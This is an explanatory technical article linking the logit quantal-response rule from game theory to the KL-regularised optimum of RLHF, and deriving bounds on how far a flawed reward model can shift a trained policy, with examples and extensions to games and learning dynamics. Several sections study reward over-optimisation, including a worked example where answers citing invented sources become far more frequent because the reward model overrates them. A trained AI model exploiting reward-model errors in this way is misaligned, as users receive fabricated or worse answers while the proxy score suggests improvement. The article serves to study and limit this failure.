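# Does a KL Penalty Limit the Exploitation of a Wrong Reward? From Quantal Response to RLHF

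## What do quantal response and the KL penalty in RLHF have in common?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns from the comparisons to score new answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The learned score is imperfect, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, weighted by a coefficient, β.

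Quantal response is a model of choice from game theory, about two decades older than RLHF. It describes people who usually pick the better option but err more often when the options are close in payoff. A parameter sets how weakly choices depend on payoffs. The best-known version of the model gives the same formula for choice probabilities as the optimum of RLHF training.

The shared formula suggests that the KL penalty might make a faulty reward fairly harmless. Under quantal response, a small mistake about payoffs changes behaviour only a little, and a language model trained with the penalty follows the same rule. Practitioners already justify the penalty in similar terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it because training on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues,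 2026) credits it with preventing over-optimisation of the reward. How much of this follows from the formula depends on what counts as an error in the payoffs and what counts as exploiting one.

### From best response to quantal response

Standard game theory assumes that each player forms beliefs about what the others will do and picks the action with the highest expected payoff, called the best response. This choice depends only on which action has the higher expected payoff, not on the size of the difference. Suppose action A has an expected payoff of 10 and action B has one of 10.1. The player always picks B. If A's expected payoff is then corrected to 10.2, the player always picks A. The closer the two payoffs are, the smaller the correction needed to reverse the choice.

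People do not choose like this. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces the idea of noisy choice to psychologists who asked subjects which of two lights was brighter. The subjects rarely erred when the difference was large, but did little better than chance when it was tiny. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought this kind of choice into game theory ("quantal" is an old statistical word for choice among discrete options). In its model, players respond to payoffs, but noisily, and expect others to do the same. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) calls such players "better responders" rather than best responders.

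The usual form is the logit rule. If action a has expected payoff u(a), the player chooses it with probability

P(a) = exp(u(a)/β) / Σ exp(u(a′)/β),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β is the temperature. As it grows, the choice approaches a uniform draw; as it shrinks to zero, the rule turns back into best response. At β = 1 the player above chooses B with probability 52.5% before the correction to A's payoff and 47.5% after it. At β = 0.01 the same correction takes B from over 99.99% to under 0.01%. The rule is smooth at any positive temperature, but whether an error is small depends on its size relative to β.

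Economists estimate β from behaviour, whereas in RLHF the developer chooses it. In their primer *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) work through a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always earns a player 4 or 5 points less than defecting. The logit rule predicts about 15% cooperation at β = 2.5 and almost none at β = 0.25. In another prisoner's dilemma, the prediction at β = 2.5 came close to the cooperation rate of 20–25% in an earlier laboratory experiment.

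### Two derivations of the logit rule

One derivation starts from noise. Before each decision the player perceives every payoff with an error, as u(a) + β·ε(a), and picks the action that looks best. The errors ε are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Hold the draw for action a at x. Action a beats a rival a′ if the rival's draw is below x + (u(a) − u(a′))/β. The draws are independent, so the probabilities of beating each rival multiply. Multiplying them together with the density of the draw x gives

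exp(−x) · exp(−S·exp(−x)), with S = Σ exp((u(a′) − u(a))/β).

The integral of this over all x is 1/S, which is the logit rule. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the same reasoning gives the probit, a slightly different S-shaped curve.

In the other derivation there is no noise, and the player chooses the probability of each action to maximise expected payoff plus β times entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(a)·log P(a), is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so this term rewards the player for spreading choices out. The solution is again the logit rule. *Epidemic Population Games And Perturbed Best Response Dynamics* (Park, Certorio and colleagues, 2024) presents both forms and uses a more general result that choice under random payoff noise with a positive density is equivalent to maximising expected payoff minus a suitable convex penalty on the probabilities.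 An observer who sees only the choice frequencies therefore cannot tell whether β measures the size of a player's mistakes or the weight of a penalty.

### How RLHF works

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the approach on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the better clip in each pair. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these judgements, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

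The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))).

This is the logit rule with two options and β = 1, and the human rater is the quantal responder. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also treats fitting the reward model as maximum-likelihood estimation of a logit choice model. It warns that when raters disagree, a score fitted to their pooled comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", since it also depends on whose comparisons enter the data and how the training loss combines them. Christiano and colleagues departed from the logit rule by allowing for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

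Comparisons identify only differences in reward, not its overall level. The level isn't needed later, because adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities under the logit rule.

For language models, the thing to train is a policy: a rule π that gives each possible response y to a prompt a probability π(y). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained such a policy on a learned reward r̂ together with a KL penalty. The aim is to maximise

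E[r̂(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0), with KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y)),

where the expectation is over responses from π. The reference policy π0 is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, that is, after training on example answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it carries the fluency and instruction-following that developers want to keep.

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If a policy always gives one response, and the reference gives that response a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces, but it stays finite if the policy only drops responses that the reference produces.

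In practice, the training program calculates the penalty for each token (a word or part of a word) from its log-probability ratio, and usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the response. These algorithms only approximate the objective above. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) distinguishes the ideal objective from these approximations, and notes that the same objective covers training that uses automatic checks of correctness instead of a reward model.

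### The optimum of RLHF is a logit rule

The optimal policy takes a few lines to find, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives them in full. Take a single prompt, and attach a multiplier c to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r̂(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + c = 0.

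Solving for log π(y) gives log π0(y) + r̂(y)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π(y) = π0(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The objective is strictly concave, as *EXACT* (2026) points out in its version of the proof, so this logit policy is the only maximiser.

If the reference is uniform over n responses, the factor 1/n cancels between the numerator and Z, leaving the standard logit rule. Quantal response is therefore the special case of the RLHF optimum with a uniform reference. The objectives also match, because the KL divergence from a uniform reference is log n minus the entropy of π, so penalising KL and rewarding entropy differ only by a constant.

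Researchers have used this link in both directions. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduces a learning algorithm with a KL penalty towards a policy called the magnet. In two-player zero-sum games, the algorithm converges to a quantal response equilibrium if the magnet is uniform, and otherwise to the corresponding KL-regularised solution. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of RLHF in which two policies compete to give the preferred response. It describes the solution as a unique quantal response equilibrium, in which each response's log-probability equals its log-probability under the reference policy plus its payoff divided by β, up to a constant.

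A non-uniform reference does change what the temperature protects. For any two responses, the optimum satisfies

log(π(y)/π(y′)) = log(π0(y)/π0(y′)) + (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))/β.

Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give a bad answer as a good one, and the reward model correctly scores the good one higher by 1. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(2), about 7.4. The trained model is still about 2.7 times as likely to give the bad answer, because the penalty limits every change to the odds, including corrections that developers want. Yang and colleagues analyse this case in general and regard the outcome as a correct trade-off under the objective, given a poor reference.

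The sources use conflicting notation for the temperature. Game theorists often use λ for its inverse, the precision. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses λ for the KL coefficient itself. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes the coefficient as 1/γ, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses β for the inverse temperature.

| Work | Symbol | Conversion to temperature β |
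|---|---|---|
| Goeree and colleagues (2018 primer) | λ, precision | β = 1/λ |
| Goeree and colleagues (2005); Park and colleagues | µ | β = µ |
| Sokota and colleagues | α | β = α |
| Yang and colleagues; Horwitz and colleagues | β | unchanged |
| *GIFT* | λ, KL coefficient | β = λ |
| *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* | γ | β = 1/γ |
| *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* | β, inverse temperature | β = 1 / (that symbol) |

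### Fresh noise and fixed error

The formulas agree, but the two settings involve different kinds of error. In the noise derivation, the payoffs are correct and the chooser misperceives them, with a new error drawn at every decision. Goeree and colleagues note that the same person facing the same two lights again may decide differently. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) list other interpretations of the noise, such as miscalculation or parts of a player's utility that the model omits. Whatever the source of the noise, in the logit case every action is equally likely to get a favorable draw.

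The assumption that noise treats the options alike matters. Goeree and colleagues construct a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2 in which the better option has no noise. The worse option gets a bonus of 2 with probability p, and otherwise a loss that brings its average noise to zero. The player then picks the worse option with probability p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1. Haile and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise may differ in distribution between options, or may be correlated across them, quantal response can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has a positive probability.

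A reward model's error is less even-handed still. Write the proxy reward r̂(y) as the true reward r∗(y) plus an error e(y). If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, it does so each time it scores one, and the error does not average out over thousands of training steps. The optimal policy is proportional to

π0(y)·exp(r∗(y)/β)·exp(e(y)/β),

so the error enters in exactly the same way as the true reward, and training shifts probability towards overrated responses as readily as towards good ones. The trained policy still has fresh noise of its own, because it samples its answers. Raising β adds to that noise and weakens the pull of r̂, but leaves e(y) as it was.

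The logit rule is still smooth in RLHF, because its smoothness holds for any change in payoffs, lasting or momentary. But errors no longer cancel out over repeated choices.

A second, separate reason to expect the penalty to protect against a wrong reward is that the reward's errors may be smaller near the reference policy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one purpose of the KL term is to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise motivates the penalty by cases in which the learned preferences are more accurate near the reference policy. Quantal response theory has no counterpart to this argument, because nobody supposes that payoffs are better known for a player who chooses at random.

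### Three meanings of "exploit"

A small example separates three things people may mean when they say that a policy exploits its reward. Suppose 99% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary and have true and proxy rewards of 0. The other 1% cite invented sources and have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them +2. The error is 3 on these answers and 0 on the rest, so the error span s, the largest error minus the smallest, is 3. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the flawed answers relative to the ordinary ones by exp(4), about 55, and their share rises from 1% to 36%.

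One meaning is movement, which is how far the error shifts the policy from the one the correct reward would have produced. With the true reward and the same β, the share of flawed answers would have been 0.14%. The sensitivity bounds for logit choice limit this movement in terms of the ratio s/β.

Another is overstatement, the amount by which the rise in proxy reward exceeds the rise in true reward. In the example, the average proxy reward rises by 0.69 while the average true reward falls by 0.35, an overstatement of 1.04. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports a similar quantity in experiments, the gap between the proxy's score and a "gold" reward model's score. Bounds on how much the average error can rise for a given KL divergence apply to overstatement.

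Developers care most about harm, the fall in true reward from the reference policy to the trained one, which is 0.35 here. By definition, harm equals overstatement minus the gain in proxy reward (1.04 − 0.69), so a policy can exploit its reward in the other two senses and do no harm. If the flawed answers had been good ones, with a true reward of +1 but still scored +2, training would have produced the same policy and the same rise in the proxy. The error would still have moved the policy, raising the share of these answers from 7% to 36%, and the proxy would still have overstated the gain, but the true reward would have gone up by 0.35. Limiting harm therefore also requires a lower bound on the gain in proxy reward. The KL penalty provides one, because at the exact optimum the gain is at least β times the KL divergence.

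## How far can a payoff error move a single logit choice?

For a given prompt, π∗ is the logit policy for the true reward r∗, and π̂ is the logit policy for the proxy r̂ = r∗ + e. Both policies have the same reference π0 and temperature β, so the gap between them is the movement caused by the error e. For a single chooser who follows the logit rule exactly, this movement has a strict limit that depends only on the error span s and β.

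### The bound on log-probabilities

Divide the formula for π̂(y) by the formula for π∗(y). The reference probabilities and the true rewards cancel, which leaves

log(π̂(y)/π∗(y)) = e(y)/β − log(Ẑ/Z∗),

where Ẑ and Z∗ are the numbers that make each policy's probabilities sum to 1. The ratio Ẑ/Z∗ equals the average of exp(e/β) over responses drawn from π∗. An average lies between the smallest and the largest value, so log(Ẑ/Z∗) lies between min e/β and max e/β. The right-hand side is therefore never above s/β and never below −s/β. Under the proxy, no response is more than exp(s/β) times as likely as it would have been under the true reward, or less than exp(−s/β) times as likely.

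If the error is the same number c for every response, both terms on the right equal c/β and cancel, so adding a constant to all rewards leaves the policy unchanged.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar bound for language models, with 2·max|e|/β in place of s/β. The proof uses max|e|/β for the change in the exponential and max|e|/β for the change in Z. The span is at most twice the largest absolute error, and it can be half of that. In the earlier example, the error was 3 on answers that cite invented sources and 0 on the others. At β = 0.5, the maximum factor is exp(6), about 400, using the span, and exp(12), about 160,000, using the published bound. The flawed answers became 260 times as likely, going from 0.14% to 36%.

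The term log(Ẑ/Z∗) is the same for every response, so the responses' log-ratios fit in an interval of length s/β. This interval contains 0 because probabilities that sum to 1 cannot all rise or all fall. The odds of any group of responses against the rest therefore change by a factor of at most exp(s/β). The odds of the flawed answers changed by a factor of exactly exp(6).

### From ratios to probabilities

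A response that becomes 400 times as likely may still be very rare. A Lipschitz constant bounds the absolute change in probabilities. It is the largest possible ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. The function here is the softmax, the machine-learning name for the logit rule. The argument also holds for a non-uniform reference, because adding β·log π0(y) to each reward turns the RLHF policy into an ordinary softmax.

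Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, proved that the constant is at most 1/β when both changes are measured as Euclidean distances, and many later papers used this figure. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, showed that the tight constant is half that, 1/(2β), for every ℓp distance, from the sum of the absolute changes to the largest single change.

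Raising the payoff of action a by a small amount raises P(a) at the rate P(a)(1 − P(a))/β. Also lowering every other payoff by the same amount doubles the rate to 2P(a)(1 − P(a))/β, which is the worst case. Since P(a)(1 − P(a)) is largest at P(a) = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, the rate is at most 1/(2β). Nair also gives a numerical example with ten options, two at payoff 0 and eight at −20. At β = 1 the measured ratio is 0.49999995, just below the bound of 0.5.

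Adding the same error to every payoff doesn't change the choice probabilities, so it is more useful to state the result in terms of the error's span, s. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* that the absolute changes in probability add up to at most s/(2β). Half of that sum is probability gained and half is probability lost, so the chance of any one kind of answer can shift by at most s/(4β).

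### An example with two actions

Suppose two actions have true payoffs of 1.0 and 0.9, and an error of 0.2 raises the second action's apparent payoff to 1.1. The reference is uniform and s = 0.2.

| Rule | P(first action), correct payoffs | P(first action), with the error | True expected payoff, correct payoffs | True expected payoff, with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, β = 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.953 | 0.948 |
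| Logit, β = 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.988 | 0.912 |
| Best response | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

At β = 1 the probability moves by just under 0.05, and the limit s/(4β) is exactly 0.05. At β = 0.05 the limit is 1, which any change in probability satisfies. The bound on odds is still useful there, because it implies that a probability can change by at most tanh(s/(4β)), which is 0.76. The example reaches this limit because the error exactly reverses the odds. The error of 0.2 is four times the temperature, large enough that the player has in effect switched options.

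### The loss is second-order, in one sense

A policy can move without losing much. Let J(π) be the regularised true objective, which is the expected true reward minus β·KL(π‖π0). The logit formula for π∗ can be turned round to give the reward:

r∗(y) = β·log(π∗(y)/π0(y)) + β·log Z∗.

Put this into J(π). The terms in π0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z∗ − β·KL(π‖π∗).

The second term vanishes at π = π∗, so the best attainable value is β·log Z∗. Optimising the proxy instead loses exactly

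J(π∗) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π∗).

This is an identity, with no assumption about the size of the error.

The interval of length s/β now gives an upper limit. The argument comes from research on data privacy, where the same formula is in use for a different purpose. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, set it out in a few lines, simplifying a proof by Cesar and Rogers. Draw y from π̂ and let L = log(π̂(y)/π∗(y)). The mean of L is KL(π̂‖π∗), and the mean of exp(−L) is Σ π∗(y), which is 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, states that if L stays within an interval of length η, the mean of exp(−L) is at most exp(−E[L] + η²/8). Hence 1 ≤ exp(−KL + η²/8), and the KL divergence is at most η²/8. With η = s/β, the loss in the regularised objective satisfies

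J(π∗) − J(π̂) ≤ s²/(8β).

The bound relies on the log-ratios all lying in a single interval of length s/β. If we knew only that each lay between −s/β and s/β, the interval would be twice as long and the bound four times as large.

A best responder has no such protection. If ŷ has the highest proxy reward and y∗ the highest true reward, then r̂(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y∗), so the true loss r∗(y∗) − r∗(ŷ) is at most e(ŷ) − e(y∗), which can be as large as s. In the two-action example, the best responder loses only 0.1 because the true rewards differ by only 0.1. If the second action's true reward were 0.81, the error would raise its proxy reward to 1.01, and the best responder would lose 0.19 out of a possible 0.2.

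The quadratic bound is accurate only when the temperature is not small compared with the error. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derive the largest KL divergence that a log-ratio range of η permits:

η/(exp(η) − 1) + log((exp(η) − 1)/η) − 1.

Setting η = s/β and multiplying by β gives the worst possible loss.

| Temperature | Worst loss in the regularised objective | Simple bound s²/(8β) |
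|---|---|---|
| β = s | 0.123·s | 0.125·s |
| β = s/4 | 0.417·s | 0.5·s |
| β = s/10 | 0.670·s | 1.25·s |
| β = s/100 | 0.944·s | 12.5·s |

As β goes to zero, the worst loss approaches s, the same as the best responder's. Smoothing gives substantial protection only if the temperature is of the same order as the error span or larger.

J includes the KL term, so a drop in true reward can be partly offset in J if the policy also moves closer to the reference. Suppose two actions have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, β = 1, and an error adds 0.2 to the reward of the worse action. The probability of the better action falls from 0.731 to 0.690, so expected true reward falls by 0.041, but J falls by only 0.004. Halving the error cuts the fall in J to about a quarter, but the fall in true reward only to about half. The loss in J is second-order in the error because π∗ maximises J,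 so J is flat there. Expected true reward is generally not flat at π∗, so a small error can reduce it in proportion to the error's size. The guarantee for true reward alone is therefore weaker, limiting the change in its expected value to at most s/(4β) times the gap between the best and worst true rewards.

### What smoothing costs

Raising β shrinks every one of these bounds, but it also makes the player choose worse when the payoffs are right. In the two-action example at β = 1, the logit player loses 0.0475 from smoothing alone, compared with a best responder, which is almost ten times the further 0.005 it loses from the payoff error.

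With n actions and a uniform reference, the logit policy's expected payoff is at most β·log n below max r∗, the payoff of the best action. The policy maximizes expected payoff plus β times entropy. Choosing the best action with certainty has zero entropy, so it scores max r∗ on this objective. The logit policy scores at least as much, and entropy contributes at most β·log n to its score, so its expected payoff is at least max r∗ − β·log n.

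For a language model with a uniform reference, this guarantee would be too weak to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are n = 50,000^100 possible answers of 100 tokens, so log n is about 1,080. A trained reference model gives a much tighter bound. By the same argument, the payoff loss is at most β·log(1/π0(y)), where y is the best response. If the reference gives y a probability of one in a million, the loss is at most about 14β.

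Under a uniform reference, a logit player who follows the proxy ends up at most β·log n + s²/(8β) below the best true payoff. Raising the temperature β increases the first term and reduces the second. The bound is smallest at β = s/√(8·log n), where it equals s·√(log n/2). For two actions, this is 0.59·s. With eight or more actions, it exceeds s, so it is a weaker guarantee than the bound of s for a player who best responds to the proxy.

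A better choice rule would not help much. Suppose all n proxy rewards are equal. Any rule must give at least one action a probability of 1/n or less. If that action's true reward is higher than the others' by s, the rule loses at least s·(1 − 1/n). Smoothing can therefore at best halve the worst-case loss relative to the best action when there are two actions, and reduce it by a tenth of a percent when there are a thousand. This is compatible with the small figure s²/(8β) at high temperatures, which measures the distance to π∗, because π∗ itself has a lower payoff than the best action as a result of staying near the reference.

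### The exponential mechanism

Computer scientists have relied on the log-ratio bound for almost two decades in differential privacy, where they can verify its assumption. Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results computed from personal data. A randomised procedure meets the standard at level ε if changing one person's data changes the log-probability of any output by at most ε, so someone who sees the output learns little about any individual.

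In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, applied this standard to auctions and other procedures in which people may lie about what they want. Their exponential mechanism gives each option y a score q(y) computed from everyone's data, and picks y with probability proportional to

exp(ε·q(y)/(2Δ)).

The exponential mechanism from differential privacy is the logit rule with a uniform reference and β = 2Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person's data can change any score. One person can raise some scores by Δ and lower others by Δ, so the span s of the change is at most 2Δ, and s/β is at most ε. The privacy guarantee is therefore the log-ratio bound, applied to a change in one person's data instead of a reward error.

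Privacy researchers also found that the span is the right measure. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (Durfee and Rogers, 2019) defined "range-bounded" procedures, whose log-ratios all lie in one short interval. It showed that the exponential mechanism needs only half the temperature if a person's data can move the scores only in the same direction, because the span of the change is then Δ instead of 2Δ.

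The limit on influence also limits what anyone gains by lying. Suppose the outcomes differ in value to a bidder by at most 100, and ε = 0.1. A false report shifts at most ε/4 of the probability, so the bidder gains at most 2.5 from it, whatever the others report. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, credits McSherry and Talwar with the general result that differentially private mechanisms are approximately truthful in this sense. A group of k people acting together can change log-probabilities by at most k·ε, so the group's gain from lying is limited too.

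McSherry and Talwar's main application shows how unstable exact optimisation can be. A seller with unlimited copies of a digital good wants the single price that maximises revenue. One bidder can change the best price greatly, and a small change in price can take revenue from its maximum to zero. For example, if every buyer's limit is 10, a price of 10.01 sells nothing. But one bidder can change the revenue at any given price by no more than that price. If the seller caps prices, the cap bounds Δ, and a price drawn by the exponential mechanism barely depends on any one bid.

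The same insensitivity weakens the reason to be honest. A bidder who lies gains little but may also lose little, because a report has little influence whether it is honest or false.

### Which errors the bound covers

An auction designer can work out Δ from the rules before anyone bids, but a language model developer has no comparable way to find s. Limiting the reward model's output to a fixed range still leaves s unknown and possibly large. If the proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and 10, the error span may be 20, and at β = 0.1 the permitted factor is then exp(200).

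The span also depends on the worst errors among all the responses that the reference could produce, however unlikely, so accuracy on typical answers is not enough to keep it small. Suppose all true rewards are 0, and the reward model is correct on every response except one string of gibberish, which it scores at 10. If the reference produces the gibberish with probability 10⁻²⁰, the average error under the reference is 10⁻¹⁹, and no realistic test on sampled answers would reveal the flaw. At β = 1, the optimal policy produces the gibberish with probability of only about 2·10⁻¹⁶. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the gibberish's weight by exp(100), about 3·10⁴³, and the optimal policy produces almost nothing else. This is consistent with the bound, since s/β is 100.

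Even a small s/β limits only the distance between π̂ and π∗. Determining whether training has left the model worse than the reference policy requires a separate calculation.

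## Does the limit survive when players react to each other and learn?

The limits for a single chooser assume that the true payoffs are fixed. In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, so an error that shifts one player's choices also changes the others' expected payoffs. Their reactions then change the first player's expected payoffs. Depending on the game, this loop can enlarge or shrink the original shift.

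### Equilibrium as a fixed point

In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player follows the logit rule and correctly anticipates how often the others choose each action. McKelvey and Palfrey define it as a fixed point, meaning that calculating each action's expected payoff against the equilibrium strategies and applying the logit rule returns the same strategies. Every finite game has at least one QRE, because the map from old strategies to new ones is continuous and, by Brouwer's theorem, every such map has a fixed point. As β falls to zero, QREs approach Nash equilibria, in which every player best responds to the others.

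At intermediate temperatures, the logit equilibrium can be far from the Nash equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a sum and both receive the lower one, plus a bonus for whoever named it and minus a penalty for the other. Each earns more by naming slightly less than the other, so in the Nash equilibrium both name the lowest sum allowed. But if each expects the other to sometimes name too high a sum, higher claims become worth trying, which makes still higher claims worth trying. Goeree and colleagues note that for some versions of the game, the logit equilibrium puts almost all the probability near the highest sums allowed.

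### How feedback multiplies an error

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the other player chooses A with probability p, then A pays p and B pays 1 − p, so A is ahead by 2p − 1. Now let both players overrate A by δ. In a symmetric QRE,

p = logistic((2p − 1 + δ)/β), with logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Without the error, p = 1/2 is a solution. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so a small δ initially raises each player's p by δ/(4β). That raises A's lead by twice as much, which raises p again, by 1/(2β) times the first rise. The next round adds 1/(2β) times the second rise, and so on. If β is above 1/2 the series converges, and the total shift is the initial one times

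1/(1 − 1/(2β)).

The multiplier is 2 at β = 1, 6 at β = 0.6 and 51 at β = 0.51. At β = 0.6, an error of 0.02 would move a player from 50% to 50.8% if the opponent never reacts. If both players react, the same error would move the equilibrium to 54.9%.

A similar argument gives a limit for any two-player game, if the temperature is high enough. Let D be the most that a change in the opponent's action can alter the payoff difference between two of a player's own actions. In the matching game D is 2, since A is ahead by 1 against an opponent who plays A and behind by 1 against one who plays B. If the opponent shifts a fraction t of the probability, the player's expected payoffs change by a span of at most s + D·t, where s is the error span. The single-chooser limit then allows the player to shift at most (s + D·t)/(4β). Let t be the larger of the two players' shifts, and it follows that

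t ≤ s/(4β − D), provided β > D/4.

Small errors in the matching game reach this limit. The limit also implies that the QRE is unique above D/4, because t must be zero when there is no error.

Below β = 1/2 the matching game has three equilibria. At β = 0.4 the players choose A with probability 14.5%, 50% or 85.5%, and the 50% equilibrium is unstable. Suppose they are at 14.5% when the error appears.

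| Error δ in favour of A | P(A) if the opponent stays at 14.5% | P(A) once both have reacted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 0.03 | 15.4% | 17.5% |
| 0.06 | 16.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.065 | 16.6% | 89.4% |

When the error reaches about 0.062, the low equilibrium disappears and the players move to the high one. At an error of 0.065, they shift by 75 percentage points, although the single-chooser limit s/(4β) allows only 4. Correcting the error afterwards doesn't reverse the shift, because 85.5% is also an equilibrium under the correct payoffs.

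*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) describes games, including the prisoner's dilemma, that have only one Nash equilibrium but can have several logit equilibria at positive temperatures. Checking that a game has only one Nash equilibrium is therefore not enough either.

### Why zero-sum games are safer

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the logit equilibrium is unique at every positive temperature β. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) builds on this result to try to infer both payoffs and temperature from observed play. When the payoffs are wrong, the equilibrium moves by an amount of order s/β, however low the temperature.

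The proof works by comparing the two equilibria. Let M be the matrix of payoffs to the row player, who plays p, while the column player plays q and wants the payoff to be low. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives

β·log p = Mq + constant, and β·log q = −Mᵀp + constant.

Let p̂ and q̂ solve the same equations with M + E in place of M, where E is the error. Subtract the old equations from the new ones, multiply the row player's by p̂ − p and the column player's by q̂ − q, and add the results. The constants drop out because changes in probability sum to zero. The terms in M drop out as well, because they appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

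β·[KL(p̂‖p) + KL(p‖p̂) + KL(q̂‖q) + KL(q‖q̂)] = (p̂ − p)·Eq̂ − (q̂ − q)·Eᵀp̂.

If the row player shifts a fraction a of the probability and the column player a fraction b, the right-hand side is at most s·(a + b). Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence, makes each of the row player's KL terms at least 2a² and each of the column player's at least 2b². So 4β(a² + b²) ≤ s(a + b), and therefore

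(a + b)/2 ≤ s/(4β).

On average, then, the two players move no further than a single chooser could. This follows from a property called strong monotonicity. The penalty pulls the two equilibria together, more strongly the further apart they are, and the conflict between the players does nothing to push them apart. In the matching game, the players' common interest does push the equilibria apart.

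The feedback in the matching game reverses if the column player instead wins when the actions differ. If only the row player overrates A, the row player's move towards A leads the column player to move towards B, which makes A less attractive to the row player. The row player's shift is then the single-chooser shift times 1/(1 + 1/(4β²)), a factor of 0.8 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 0.6.

*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) covers larger groups in which each player plays two-player games with its neighbours and all players' payoffs sum to zero. With entropy regularisation, the equilibrium is unique there too.

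*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes QRE as an attempt to accommodate imperfect knowledge of the payoff matrix. That imperfection is random Gumbel noise, but in a zero-sum game the limit also holds for a lasting error.

### Two processes called logit dynamics

An equilibrium only matters if players get there. Economists use the name "logit dynamics" for two different processes, and temperature affects them differently.

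In the one that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, and later Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm, studied, a large population adjusts smoothly. The share choosing each action moves towards the share that the logit rule prescribes:

dp/dt = (logit response to p) − p.

The process stops only at a QRE. In the matching game with β above 1/2, it reaches the unique equilibrium from any starting point, and deviations near that equilibrium shrink at a rate of 1 − 1/(2β). The multiplier on errors is the inverse of this rate, so at β = 0.6 the population is six times as sensitive to an error as a single chooser and takes six times as long to settle. When β is below 1/2, the equilibrium the population reaches depends on where it starts. In smooth fictitious play, a related process, each player plays a logit response to the average of the others' past actions. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked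 Separable Interactions* shows that smooth fictitious play converges to the QRE in zero-sum network games.

In *Penalty-Regulated Dynamics and Robust Learning Procedures in Games*, Coucheney, Gaujal and Mertikopoulos (2013) study players who see only their own payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every action, giving recent payoffs more weight, and chooses by a smoothed best response to the scores. In potential games, where a single function gives any player's gain from switching actions, play converges close to a Nash equilibrium even if the players' observations are noisy or out of date. This holds for errors that average out over time, but if an error persists, the players converge to an equilibrium of the game with the wrong payoffs.

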